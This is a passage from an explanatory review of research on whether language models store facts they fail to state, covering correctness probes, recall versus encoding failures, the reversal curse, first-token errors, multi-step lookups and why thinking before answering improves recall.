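The probe may instead be detecting the model's own later verdict on the answer. That verdict usually matches whether the answer is right, so Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked at right answers that a model rejected when asked about them and wrong ones that it endorsed. Lu built simple probes from the average difference between hidden states for right and wrong answers. Each probe was built on either mathematics or questions about film actors, then tested on the other subject. In all eight tests, across four models, the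 probes tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones, with an AUC for this reversed order of 0.57 to 0.87.

A probe trained on correctness labels may therefore track the answer that a model would stand by. But Lu tested only simple probes and selected confident conflicts, which may be rare in ordinary use. In *Inside-Out*, the probe beat P(True), a direct measure of the model's verdict, so it probably picked up more than that verdict, though it might have picked up a less noisy version of it.

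### Recognising an answer someone else supplies

The most striking cases in *Inside-Out* depend on an answer the researchers supplied. Similarly, a student who leaves a written question blank but picks the right answer on a multiple-choice test has shown some knowledge, though less than one who writes the answer unaided. Gekhman and colleagues compare their finding to the tip-of-the-tongue state and the gap between understanding a word and being able to produce it.

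The comparison is reasonable, because recognition also requires stored information. A model that had never learned anything about Volvo's buses would have no basis for ranking "Volvo Buses" above dozens of other companies. Ryle counts recognising an answer among the many ways someone can show that they know it.

But the probe reads a state that the model computes after the right answer has entered the context, so the experiment doesn't show that this answer was present in the hidden states while the model was producing a wrong one. "Volvo Buses" might activate an association that the question alone did not. In that case, the fact was in the parameters, but the model couldn't retrieve it from the question alone. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) accordingly treats hidden knowledge as ineffective recall that thinking can partly make up for.

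### How much is already in the output?

The definition of hidden knowledge compares an internal score with every possible external score, but researchers can test only a few, so a better external score could always shrink the gap. The test in *Inside-Out* was also somewhat uneven, because the probe was trained on thousands of labelled answers while the prompt for P(True) contained no worked examples. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave a similar Llama model six examples. Both P(True) and their probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 on simple true and false statements.

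Villuri and colleagues argue that most apparent hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. Their clearest case is a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which had to judge whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, even for types of argument it hadn't seen in training.

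The model's scores for "YES" and "NO" also carried this knowledge, so it was not confined to the network's internal states. The score for "YES" was always higher, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. This margin alone had an AUC of 0.89. When the researchers raised the cut-off so that only a large enough margin counted as "YES", accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect, mainly because it centred the margins on the ordinary cut-off.

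The probe's AUC was still 0.076 higher than the margin's in the smallest model, but only 0.008 higher in a model with 8 billion parameters. Some information still did not reach the output. A 4-billion-parameter model got 82 conclusions wrong, and a probe gave the correct verdict on 63% of them.

This explanation doesn't fully apply to *Inside-Out*. If a model is biased towards judging answers correct, P(True) rises for every candidate, but their order need not change, and *K* depends only on the order. A badly placed cut-off therefore can't by itself explain Gemma's 57% gap. The two studies also tested different abilities. A model can work out whether a conclusion follows from premises in its prompt, but to know who makes a particular bus, it must have stored that fact. Villuri and colleagues do show that a wrong answer and a successful probe aren't enough to establish hidden knowledge, and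 that researchers also need to check what information the output probabilities contain.

Neither study used a model with more than 9 billion parameters, partly because scoring so many answers takes a lot of computation. The gap could be larger or smaller in today's leading models, whose hidden states outside researchers usually can't inspect.

### Taking a probe to new questions

A probe that does well on one set of questions often does much worse on another. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary probe on Gemma-2-2b's answers to trivia questions. Its AUC was 0.77 on new questions from the same collection, but only 0.54 on PopQA, a set of questions about more obscure subjects.

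The researchers suspected that the probe had learned shortcuts, such as a link between an answer's length and its correctness. To remove them, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word was accurate. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer's style nor the added word helped on its own. The AUC on PopQA rose to 0.65. Across three small models, such probes scored between 0.57 and 0.68 on PopQA and between 0.68 and 0.74 on another dataset, which suggests that some of the signal carries over but is weak.

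A probe may transfer poorly because it has learned the wrong thing or because the model's hidden states don't mark truth consistently. Haller and colleagues tried to separate these causes by altering the statements and training new probes on the altered versions. They added typing errors, changed the word order to resemble Yoda's in *Star Wars*, negated statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. True and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less like what the model had probably seen in training. This happened even for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form, so the problem was at least partly in the hidden states.

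Poor transfer does little to weaken the narrow claim in *Inside-Out* that a model has stored facts it rarely expresses. One probe that works on new questions of the same kind is enough to show that. Poor transfer is a much bigger problem for using a probe as a general lie detector, or for the view that a model has a single internal marker for truth.

### When would a hidden state count as a belief?

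Suppose a probe reliably ranks Olympia above Seattle. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements, each a matter of degree, that a pattern in the hidden states should meet before anyone treats it as something like a belief.

Accuracy means that the pattern is mostly right on subjects where we would expect the model to be right. This isn't enough, because a probe might detect some other property that coincides with truth on the test set, such as being believed by most Westerners or being easy to verify online. The pattern must therefore also be coherent, giving consistent results across rewordings, negations and combinations of statements. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to Azaria and Mitchell's test, accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40%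 and 60%. Training the probes on some negated sentences didn't solve the problem.

The uniformity condition requires the same method of reading the hidden states to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for researchers' convenience, since a model could in principle track truth differently in different subjects. The use condition requires the model to rely on the pattern found in its hidden states when it generates text.

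*Inside-Out* provides good evidence of accuracy on its four kinds of question, and limited evidence of uniformity, since a single probe covered all four. It provides little evidence of coherence, because the researchers used one wording per question and didn't check related facts, such as whether a model that knows Paris is the capital of France also knows that Paris is in France.

Use is the hardest requirement for hidden knowledge to meet, because hidden knowledge is information that a model's output probabilities reflect poorly. If the information that separates "Volvo" from "BMW" had no effect on anything Gemma wrote, Herrmann and Levinstein would have little reason to call it a belief. Researchers could test for an effect by editing the hidden states along the direction that the probe reads and checking whether the model's answers change, as Li and colleagues did with Othello-GPT. P(True)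 already provides partial evidence. Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" almost no probability as a reply but 0.980 when asked whether it was correct, so some information missing from its answers could affect its output when the question took a different form. However, P(True) did not separate "Volvo Buses" from "BMW Group", which also received 0.980.

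## How often is a wrong answer a failure of recall?

Researchers can also test what a model has stored from its answers alone, without a probe. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by a team from Google and the Technion, does this with several leading models. It compares a fact the model never stored to an empty shelf, and a fact it stored but can't retrieve to a lost key. In the strongest models tested, most failures involved facts the model had stored.

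### Two tests for each fact

The researchers took facts from Wikipedia, which developers commonly use in pretraining. One is that the rock band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had encoded this fact, they recreated the conditions in which it probably learned it, by showing it the article up to "Oasis played their first gig on 14 August 1991 at" and letting it continue. An assistant might continue the text in some other reasonable way, so they also ran a version that replaced the unfinished sentence with a question. The model answered both without thinking, which made it harder to infer the fact from other facts.

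To test whether the model knows the fact, they ask four questions without the article. Two are direct, such as "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" The other two are reversed, naming the club and asking for the band. The model answers all four both with and without thinking.

Each model answers each question eight times, and another model grades the answers. The score for a question is

*g* = correct / (correct + incorrect),

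which leaves out answers that are only partly right or don't address the question. A model passes if *g* is above 0.5. It has encoded the fact if it passes at least one of the two tests that include the article, but it knows the fact only if it passes all four questions without it.

The researchers chose different rules because their tests have different purposes. If a model can complete the sentence even once in a familiar context, the fact is probably stored, and a failure on the other version may only be a problem of format. But a model that knows the fact should still answer correctly when someone rewords the question or asks it from the other direction. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tests for latent knowledge as Faghih and colleagues do, by requiring a correct answer to only one wording.

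### Five profiles

The two tests, with and without thinking, sort facts into five profiles.

| Profile | With the Oasis article | Without the article |
|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Names the Boardwalk | Passes all four questions without thinking |
| Recall with thinking | Names the Boardwalk | Passes all four only with thinking |
| Recall failure | Names the Boardwalk | Fails at least one question, even with thinking |
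| Encoding failure | Doesn't name the Boardwalk | Fails at least one question, even with thinking |
| Inference without encoding | Doesn't name the Boardwalk | Passes all four only with thinking |

In the last case, a model might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club where new bands often played. The researchers left out one other combination, in which a model knows a fact without thinking but fails both tests with the article. It occurred for fewer than 0.5% of facts.

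### What the models had stored

The benchmark has 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two with the article, the four without it, and multiple-choice versions of those four. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and used web search to discard any with more than one good answer. The researchers tested 13 models and graded more than 4 million responses.

The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for seven of the models. It leaves out inference without encoding, which never exceeded 1% for these models. The last column gives recall failures as a share of all recall and encoding failures.

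| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Recall share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 72% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 34% |
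| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 13% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 98% of the facts and GPT-5 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and GPT-5 failed to recall 34%. With thinking, these figures fell to 11% and 12%. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 but had encoded fewer facts and recalled fewer of them.

The four Gemma 3 models range from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Encoding failures fell from 85% of facts in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. The researchers conclude that a larger model stores more but can't necessarily access more. However, a model can have a recall failure only on a fact it has encoded, and the larger models had encoded many more. The smallest model failed to recall 91% of the facts it had encoded, even with thinking, and the largest only 41%, so size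 improved both storage and recall in this family.

In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but didn't know directly. It recovered a much smaller share of the facts they hadn't encoded, which the paper gives as 5% to 15% in one place and 5% to 20% in another. The detailed results support the wider range, since GPT-5 mini recovered about 19%. For the strongest models, this share is based on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro had failed to encode only about 40 and recovered about six of them.

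The researchers take this difference as evidence that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored. By itself, this is weak evidence. Facts that a model can't produce even when given the article are probably the ones it knows least well, so almost any kind of help would do less for them. The researchers also found that models trained to think gave correct answers more consistently when they thought first, which wouldn't happen if thinking only produced a wider variety of guesses. Gemma 3 models, which the researchers only told to reason step by step, became less consistent.

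### Rare facts and wording

Models do worse on obscure facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, this is mostly because it fails to recall facts it has stored, though many researchers have assumed that models never stored them. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compares facts from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Out of 100 rare facts, it had therefore failed to encode about 5 and had encoded but failed to directly recall about 35.

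Most of Gemini 3 Pro's failures on rare facts were failures of recall, but in relative terms rarity affected encoding more. The model was 11 times as likely to have failed to encode a rare fact as a popular one (5.5% against 0.5%), but only 2.4 times as likely to fail to recall a rare fact that it had encoded (36.7% against 15.4%). The encoding gap is small in percentage points because the model had encoded nearly all the facts.

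Thinking helped most with rare facts, where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of them by 20.1 points, compared with 11.3 points for popular facts.

The researchers compared questions that closely followed Wikipedia's phrasing with more conversational versions. In 104 statistical tests across the 13 models, they found no significant effect of wording. But these tests compared overall success rates, and Faghih and colleagues found that such rates can hold steady while many individual results change.

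### The reversal curse

The direction of the question mattered more. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded on direct questions, but only 74% on reverse ones.

A language model trained on a fact in one order can fail to recall it in the other, which researchers call the reversal curse. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 further on invented facts about invented people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is called Uriah Hawthorne". The largest GPT-3 model was right 96.7% of the time when questions gave the description and asked for the name, as in training, but only 0.1% of the time when they gave the name and asked for the description. For another set of facts, the training text put the name first. Given a description from this set, the model assigned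 the correct name no higher probability than a random one. The model could easily reverse a fact that was in its context, so the problem was in what it had learned from training.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it the parents' names and asked for the children, it named the child only 33% of the time, even though one right answer in ten tries was enough. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues treated this result as tentative because they didn't know what text GPT-4 had trained on, and OpenAI might have trained it to avoid giving out information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models, which had no such post-training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

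In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones when models only had to pick the answer from four options, and for nine models they were easier. The researchers argue that the models had stored the association in both directions, and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

A model could pass a multiple-choice test without having stored anything that leads from the Boardwalk to Oasis, because the options put the answer in the context. Once it sees "Oasis", it can use the fact in the direction it learned, from the band to the club, and reject the other bands. Thinking might help in a similar way, by letting a model propose some bands and check each one. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which nearly closed the gap between the two.

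Changes to training can also reduce the reversal curse, which suggests that it depends at least partly on how a model stores a fact. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and these models did far better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) shows that GLM, which has a different training objective, scored about 80% on a reversed task on which Llama scored 0%.

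### Does recognising an answer show that it was stored?

A model can also pass a multiple-choice test by working out which option fits best. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving six open models 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese and asking for the word each one defined. The models failed to produce 15% to 29% of the English words in any of 21 attempts, but could pick most of these words from four options.

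The researchers then replaced the right word with a wrong one that fitted the definition fairly well. The models chose this substitute 28% to 41% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. When the right word was an option, they chose it 48 to 61 percentage points more often. Inference therefore explains some of the models' success at recognition, but probably not most of it.

In a test without options, Xia and colleagues also gave the models the first letter of a word they had failed to produce. In English, the models produced the word 61.6% of the time, compared with 11.2% when they tried again without a hint and 4.8% when the researchers gave a wrong letter. One definition described countries managing their international relations without consulting others. Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. When told that the word began with "u", it gave the right answer, "unilateralism",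 in all 20 samples.

The first letter can't have taught the model the word, so the model must have stored it, although the letter may have helped it search for the word rather than remember it. But the same kind of hint recovered only 2% of 300 facts that weren't about words. These results are good evidence that models store words they fail to produce, but much weaker evidence that they do the same with facts like where Oasis first played.

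### Could the article give the answer away?

The encoding test has a similar weakness, since an article may help a model guess. The text before the blank in the Oasis article includes the fact that the band formed in Manchester, so the model may only need to guess a likely venue there.

The researchers tried to exclude facts that a model could guess. In their instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, they rejected "Airlink is based in Johannesburg, ___" because "South Africa" is obvious. Further checks removed nearly two-thirds of the remaining candidates. But in the same instructions, they rated "tennis player" an excellent answer for a sentence that introduces Liam Broady as "a British professional ___", which a model could guess without having read about Broady.

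Guessing can't be very easy, because the test counted only 14% of the facts as encoded in Gemma 3 1B. But larger models are probably better at it, and even a few correct guesses could change the conclusion. With thinking, GPT-5 had recall failures on 12% of the facts and encoding failures on 4%. If it had guessed 5% of the facts from the article and later failed the questions about all of them, its true rates would be about 7% for recall failures and 9% for encoding failures, so most of its failures would be due to missing facts. The result without thinking is much safer, because GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of the facts directly, and removing 5 points would still leave 29%. Researchers could measure guessing by running the encoding test on Wikipedia pages about events after a model's training ended.

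### How much of the gap comes from the rules?

An easy test of storage and a hard test of knowledge will produce a gap even if a model has no particular trouble with recall. Suppose that a model answers every question correctly 60% of the time, with or without the article. If passing a question requires at least five correct answers out of eight, the model passes 59% of questions. It would then pass at least one of the two encoding tests 84% of the time, but all four knowledge questions only 12% of the time. The model would appear to have stored most facts but be unable to recall them, although it was equally good at both tasks.

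Unlike this model, the leading models completed the articles reliably. The researchers raised the pass mark as high as 0.99, which requires every graded answer to be right, and found that these models had still encoded nearly all the facts.

Requiring both directions makes a bigger difference. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed at least one of the four questions on about 35% of the facts it had encoded, but it failed a direct question on only 17%, so counting only the direct questions would roughly halve its recall failures. Encoded facts would then make up about 78% of all its failures, assuming that it also failed on every fact it hadn't encoded, compared with 88% under the full rule. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on the rules, but most of GPT-5's failures without thinking involve stored facts under both.

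*When a Model Gets a Fact Wrong* (2026), an unsigned commentary, also argues that some gap was inevitable. It treats patterns such as the larger recall gap for rare facts as more reliable. But an easy test can hide differences in storage, so the rules could partly explain this pattern too.

Two other studies avoid the problem by comparing a model with itself before and after further training. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) describes a model whose score on open trivia questions fell from 63.1 to 43.8 after training on examples, while its multiple-choice results barely changed. The first token of the right answer also stayed near the top of the model's ranking. Some of the drop may be due to the scoring, which required an exact match and could have penalised a change in phrasing. In *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded a model's own rare correct answers made its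 recall more reliable without teaching it new facts. This works only if the model already produces the right answer sometimes, as with Olympia at a probability of 0.35.

### Beyond Wikipedia

Models are especially likely to store facts from Wikipedia, because developers value it as training text and other websites repeat much of what it contains. The researchers acknowledge that their results may not apply to other sources. Models probably store far less of what appears in only a few documents, such as a small company's records, so wrong answers about such things are more likely to be due to facts the model never stored.

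In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on harder material. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of published works and some with fewer than 50, and checked nearly 9,000 references against databases. Across 16 of the models, model size and the number of works on a topic together explained 60% of the variation in accuracy. They didn't test storage separately from recall, so we can't tell from their results how many of the false references concerned papers a model had stored.

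The newest models tested in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* date from late 2025, and its percentages may not hold for the models that have replaced them. Testing a leading model this way costs about $500, so other researchers could easily repeat the study.

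## Why does a stored answer fail to come out, and why does thinking first help?

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that the strongest models had stored most of the facts they got wrong. A model can fail to give a stored fact because it starts its answer with the wrong token, or because the network retrieves one fact too late to use it in looking up another. Thinking before answering helps with both problems and, more surprisingly, with questions that need only one fact.

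### The first token of an answer

Once a model has begun the name of the wrong city, it will usually finish that name, even if it has stored the right one.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) measured how many errors depend on this first step. The researchers tested 16 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters, on three collections of trivia and search questions. Each model first answered with greedy decoding. The researchers then asked again, but started the model's reply with the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. This is like giving someone the first sound of a word that is on the tip of their tongue. The main results exclude single-token answers, because the cue would be the whole answer.

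With this one token, 13 of the 16 models corrected between 40% and 50% of their errors, and the three weakest corrected 22% to 33%. The cue also made some correct answers wrong, but every model corrected more than three times as many errors as it introduced.

The gain depended on supplying the right token. A random first token lowered accuracy by an average of 23 percentage points. In two Llama models, a plausible but wrong first token lowered it by 7 to 15 points. A neutral opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", made almost no difference in the one model tested.

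The cue worked best when the right token already ranked near the top. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors where that token ranked second to fifth, as Olympia does in the Washington example, and 30% of the errors where the token ranked below the top thousand.

### Does the first token give the answer away?

The first token is also a hint. Someone who doesn't know which city hosted the 1900 Olympics might guess Paris after learning that it starts with "P". Some of the gain probably comes from such guessing, since longer first tokens, which reveal more of the answer, helped more.

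Sok and colleagues compared the cue with the models' own reasoning without a hint. Llama-3.1-8B reasoned step by step through each question 16 times. It found the right answer at least once for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors. This suggests that the model could often reach the answer by itself, although it may have got some right by chance in 16 tries, and the errors that the cue corrected may also be easier to fix in other ways.

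A better test gives a model two starts, one right and one wrong, to which it assigns about the same probability. The researchers ran this test on four models, using questions where the right first token wasn't among the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the model's probability. They paired questions with the same type of answer and had the model continue each question from both answers' first tokens, so each token was the right start for one question and the wrong start for the other. If the answers were Paris and London, for example, the model would continue each question once from "P" and once from "L". The swap controls for tokens that are easy to continue whatever the question is, as "Leon" is with "ardo".

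The model usually changed its answer after either start, so the change revealed little. The researchers instead measured how confidently it continued, using the average spread of its next-token distributions. They argue that if the right start were only a hint, the model should continue both starts equally confidently. When the two starts had similar probabilities (within a factor of about 2.7), the models continued the right one more confidently on 60% to 67% of questions, compared with 50% by chance.

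This is good evidence that the models had some information about the right answer, but the effect is modest. If a model recognised the right start on some questions and was at chance on the rest, it would have recognised the right start on only 20% to 33% of all the questions. A model also might not need the exact fact to do this. A question about a French writer could make a French-sounding name easier to continue, and the pairs matched only broad types such as "person" or "location". Using narrower types, such as cities or countries, made the effect slightly smaller in the one model checked, but wouldn't remove clues of this kind.

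Models rarely find the right start without help. For each question, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B complete 36 starts, one for each letter and digit. At least one completion was right for 64% of questions, but using the model's own probabilities to choose among them raised accuracy only from 50% to 52%. On questions where its original answer began with the wrong character, the model continued the right start more confidently than the typical alternative 83% of the time, but more confidently than its own wrong start only 40% of the time.

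### Do larger models fail despite knowing?

Some of the same researchers had earlier studied how models divide probability at the first token, in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026). They added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer, and counted a wrong answer as a commitment failure if the total was at least 0.2. For example, it is a commitment failure if a model gives Olympia a probability of 0.35 but answers "Seattle". Across nine post-trained Qwen and Llama models, commitment failures rose from 16% of errors in the smallest models to 47% in the largest Llama model.

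One cause is that an answer can have several names, which split its probability among different first tokens. In an example where the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral, the tokens "Saint", "St" and "C" together had about half of the probability. Greedy decoding still chose "Mos", which had 0.31, because none of the three had more than 0.24. Sampling would have started the answer correctly about half the time.

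This splitting mostly disappears in the larger post-trained models, where a single wrong token has more probability than the right one. Among errors where a post-trained model chose a wrong first token despite giving the right answer a probability of at least 0.2, the wrong token's average probability rose from about 0.3 in the smallest models to 0.49 in the largest Llama and 0.57 in the largest Qwen. In models without post-training, it stayed near 0.3 at every size. Yeom and colleagues conclude that post-training makes larger models more decisive, whether they are right or wrong.

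They also conclude that larger models fail more often on things they know, but the evidence for this is weaker. In about 80% of the commitment failures, the model started with a correct token and went wrong later, for example by writing "Adam Levine" when the answer was Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" is weak evidence that the model had stored "Adam Smith" as the answer. In only 3% to 10% of all errors did the model give a correct first token substantial probability but choose a wrong one.

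The grading may also have counted some right answers as errors, because it only checked whether the response contained an accepted answer from a list. Under this grading, Llama-3.1-70B scored 45% on questions from two collections. When Sok and colleagues had another model judge the answers, Llama-3.1-70B scored 91% on one of these collections and 54% on the other. Differences in set-up may explain part of the gap. But a right answer in an unlisted form will often begin with a correct token, so marking it wrong would inflate the number of commitment failures.

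### Errors that lead to more errors

A wrong start can also produce new false statements. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. The questions were whether a number was prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connected two cities. Both models gave "Yes" or "No" as their first token more than 95% of the time and then explained the answer.

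When the answer was wrong, the explanation had to be wrong too. GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 wasn't prime because it equals 13 × 745, but when the researchers asked in a separate conversation whether 13 divides 9,677, it answered no. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims in this way, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. These figures may be somewhat high, because the right answer to every check was "no", so a model biased towards "no" would have done well.

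These questions were hard to answer immediately because they require several steps, and a network has only a fixed number of layers to compute each token. When the researchers told the models to think step by step, errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But errors could also snowball within the reasoning. ChatGPT once listed a flight that didn't exist and used it in the next step, although it could separately recognize that the flight wasn't on the list.

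Current assistants usually think before answering questions like these, so they are less likely to end up justifying a hasty "Yes" or "No". The senator questions most resemble the recall failures discussed so far. To support an earlier answer, GPT-4 wrote that John P. Hale had attended the University of Pennsylvania, even though it had stored the right fact. When asked directly, it named his actual college, Bowdoin.

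### When a question needs two facts

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. If it answers immediately, it must look up both facts in a single pass through its layers. A question about either fact alone would need only one lookup, so a model could know both facts and still fail to name Ono.

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) examined such questions in six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers copied hidden states into another prompt that led the model to describe what the states represented. Lennon usually appeared in the early layers, at the word "Imagine", while Ono appeared in later layers, at the last word of the question. The researchers suggest that if Lennon appears too late, the remaining layers may not contain the information needed to get from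 Lennon to Ono. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the intermediate name first appeared at layer 9 on average when the model answered correctly and at layer 12 when it failed. In two of the six models, however, the name appeared no later in failures than in correct answers, so timing can't explain every failure.

To test the idea, the researchers took a hidden state from a later layer, put it back into an earlier one and ran the network from there, so that more layers could process the information already computed. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. But the researchers counted a failure as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has nearly 500 pairs, so some of these corrections may have been luck.

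*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a possible reason by training small eight-layer networks on invented facts. The networks learned every single fact. They could use a fact as the second step of a new question if it had been a second step in training, but not if they had seen it only by itself. For single facts, the lower layers found the answer, so the upper layers learned only to turn it into output, not to look anything up. Using the same layers twice largely solved the problem.

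This is similar to the looping that GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses, but looping may not be enough in a real language model. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used synthetic text in which some questions involved a linking name that had never appeared in a two-fact training example. A standard network and a looped one both answered almost none of these questions correctly. A new looped design answered them almost perfectly when the researchers trained it only on the answers. When they trained it to predict every token, as language models do, its accuracy rose and then declined.

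In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) could sometimes read the final answer to a four-fact question from an earlier layer than the intermediate names. This wouldn't happen if the model looked up the facts strictly in sequence. They did not find this reversal for two-fact questions.

Large recent models still have this difficulty when they answer without thinking. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested open models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron on questions such as the birth year of the director of *Jaws*. It used only questions for which the model had answered each separate fact correctly. The models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-fact questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions with four or more facts. They answered all the two-fact questions correctly when the prompt stated the facts under invented names, mixed with 16 misleading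 chains of facts.

Training on more text helps only slowly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), models barely learned to take two steps without writing down the first, and only in the largest training runs, which trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens of text.

Thinking first avoids much of the problem by splitting one difficult question into two simple ones. Once the model has written "John Lennon", the name is part of the context, so the second lookup can use the whole network, starting from the first layer.

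### When a familiar name produces an answer

A model may also answer confidently about a fact it has never stored. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, traces one way this happens in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, certain patterns of activity inside the network led the assistant to say it couldn't answer. When the question contained a familiar name, other patterns suppressed them, so the assistant could answer even if it hadn't stored the fact in question.

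This usually works well. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. It was also asked about Michael Batkin, a name it didn't recognise, and replied that it couldn't tell. But when the researchers activated the patterns for familiar names, the model fairly consistently answered that Batkin plays chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention, because a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper he didn't write. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress "I can't answer", even though the model couldn't recall a paper he had written.

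The first token may be wrong because the model never stored the right answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three tries, even though it was told to give a date only if it knew it. The fact that a model answers is therefore weak evidence that it has stored the answer.

### How can thinking help with a single fact?

Thinking helps with arithmetic and with questions that combine two facts because the model can work through the intermediate steps. A question such as who founded a company has no such steps, yet thinking recovers roughly half of the facts that models trained to think have stored but can't recall directly. *Thinking to Recall* investigates why.

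The researchers put 1,000 questions from each of two collections to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose thinking they could switch on or off. With up to 100 samples per question, thinking increased the share of questions that each model answered correctly at least once, nearly doubling it in some comparisons. Questions that the benchmark's creators had marked as needing reasoning or several steps didn't clearly benefit more than simple ones, though there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

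One possible explanation is that thinking helps by giving the network more computation before it answers, regardless of the thinking's content. The researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% with this filler on one question collection, SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other, EntityQuestions.

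The researchers also tested a single "Let me think." because the model might work better in thinking mode, perhaps from having had more training in that mode. Repeating the phrase worked better than using it once, so the additional computation itself helped. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then shrank.

Each filler token lets the network do more computation. But fixed filler can't put an intermediate result such as "John Lennon" back into the text, so the network can't start again from that result as it can when the result is written out.

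The researchers illustrate the effect with a question about when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without thinking, the model answered 2019. With thinking, it restated the question, planned a web search it couldn't carry out, and gave the right year, 2018. Long filler also produced 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not. The results for one question could easily be due to chance, but they match the pattern across the full set.

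On a single try, filler provided most of the benefit of ordinary thinking, with which the model's accuracy was 27.9% and 56.9%. But when the researchers also counted right answers found over many tries, even long filler never matched real thinking, so the content of the thinking must matter too.

### Related facts

When Gemini thought about these questions, it often listed facts related to the subject. The researchers suspected that these facts made the right answer easier to recall, much as thinking about one concept can remind a person of related ones. They call this factual priming.

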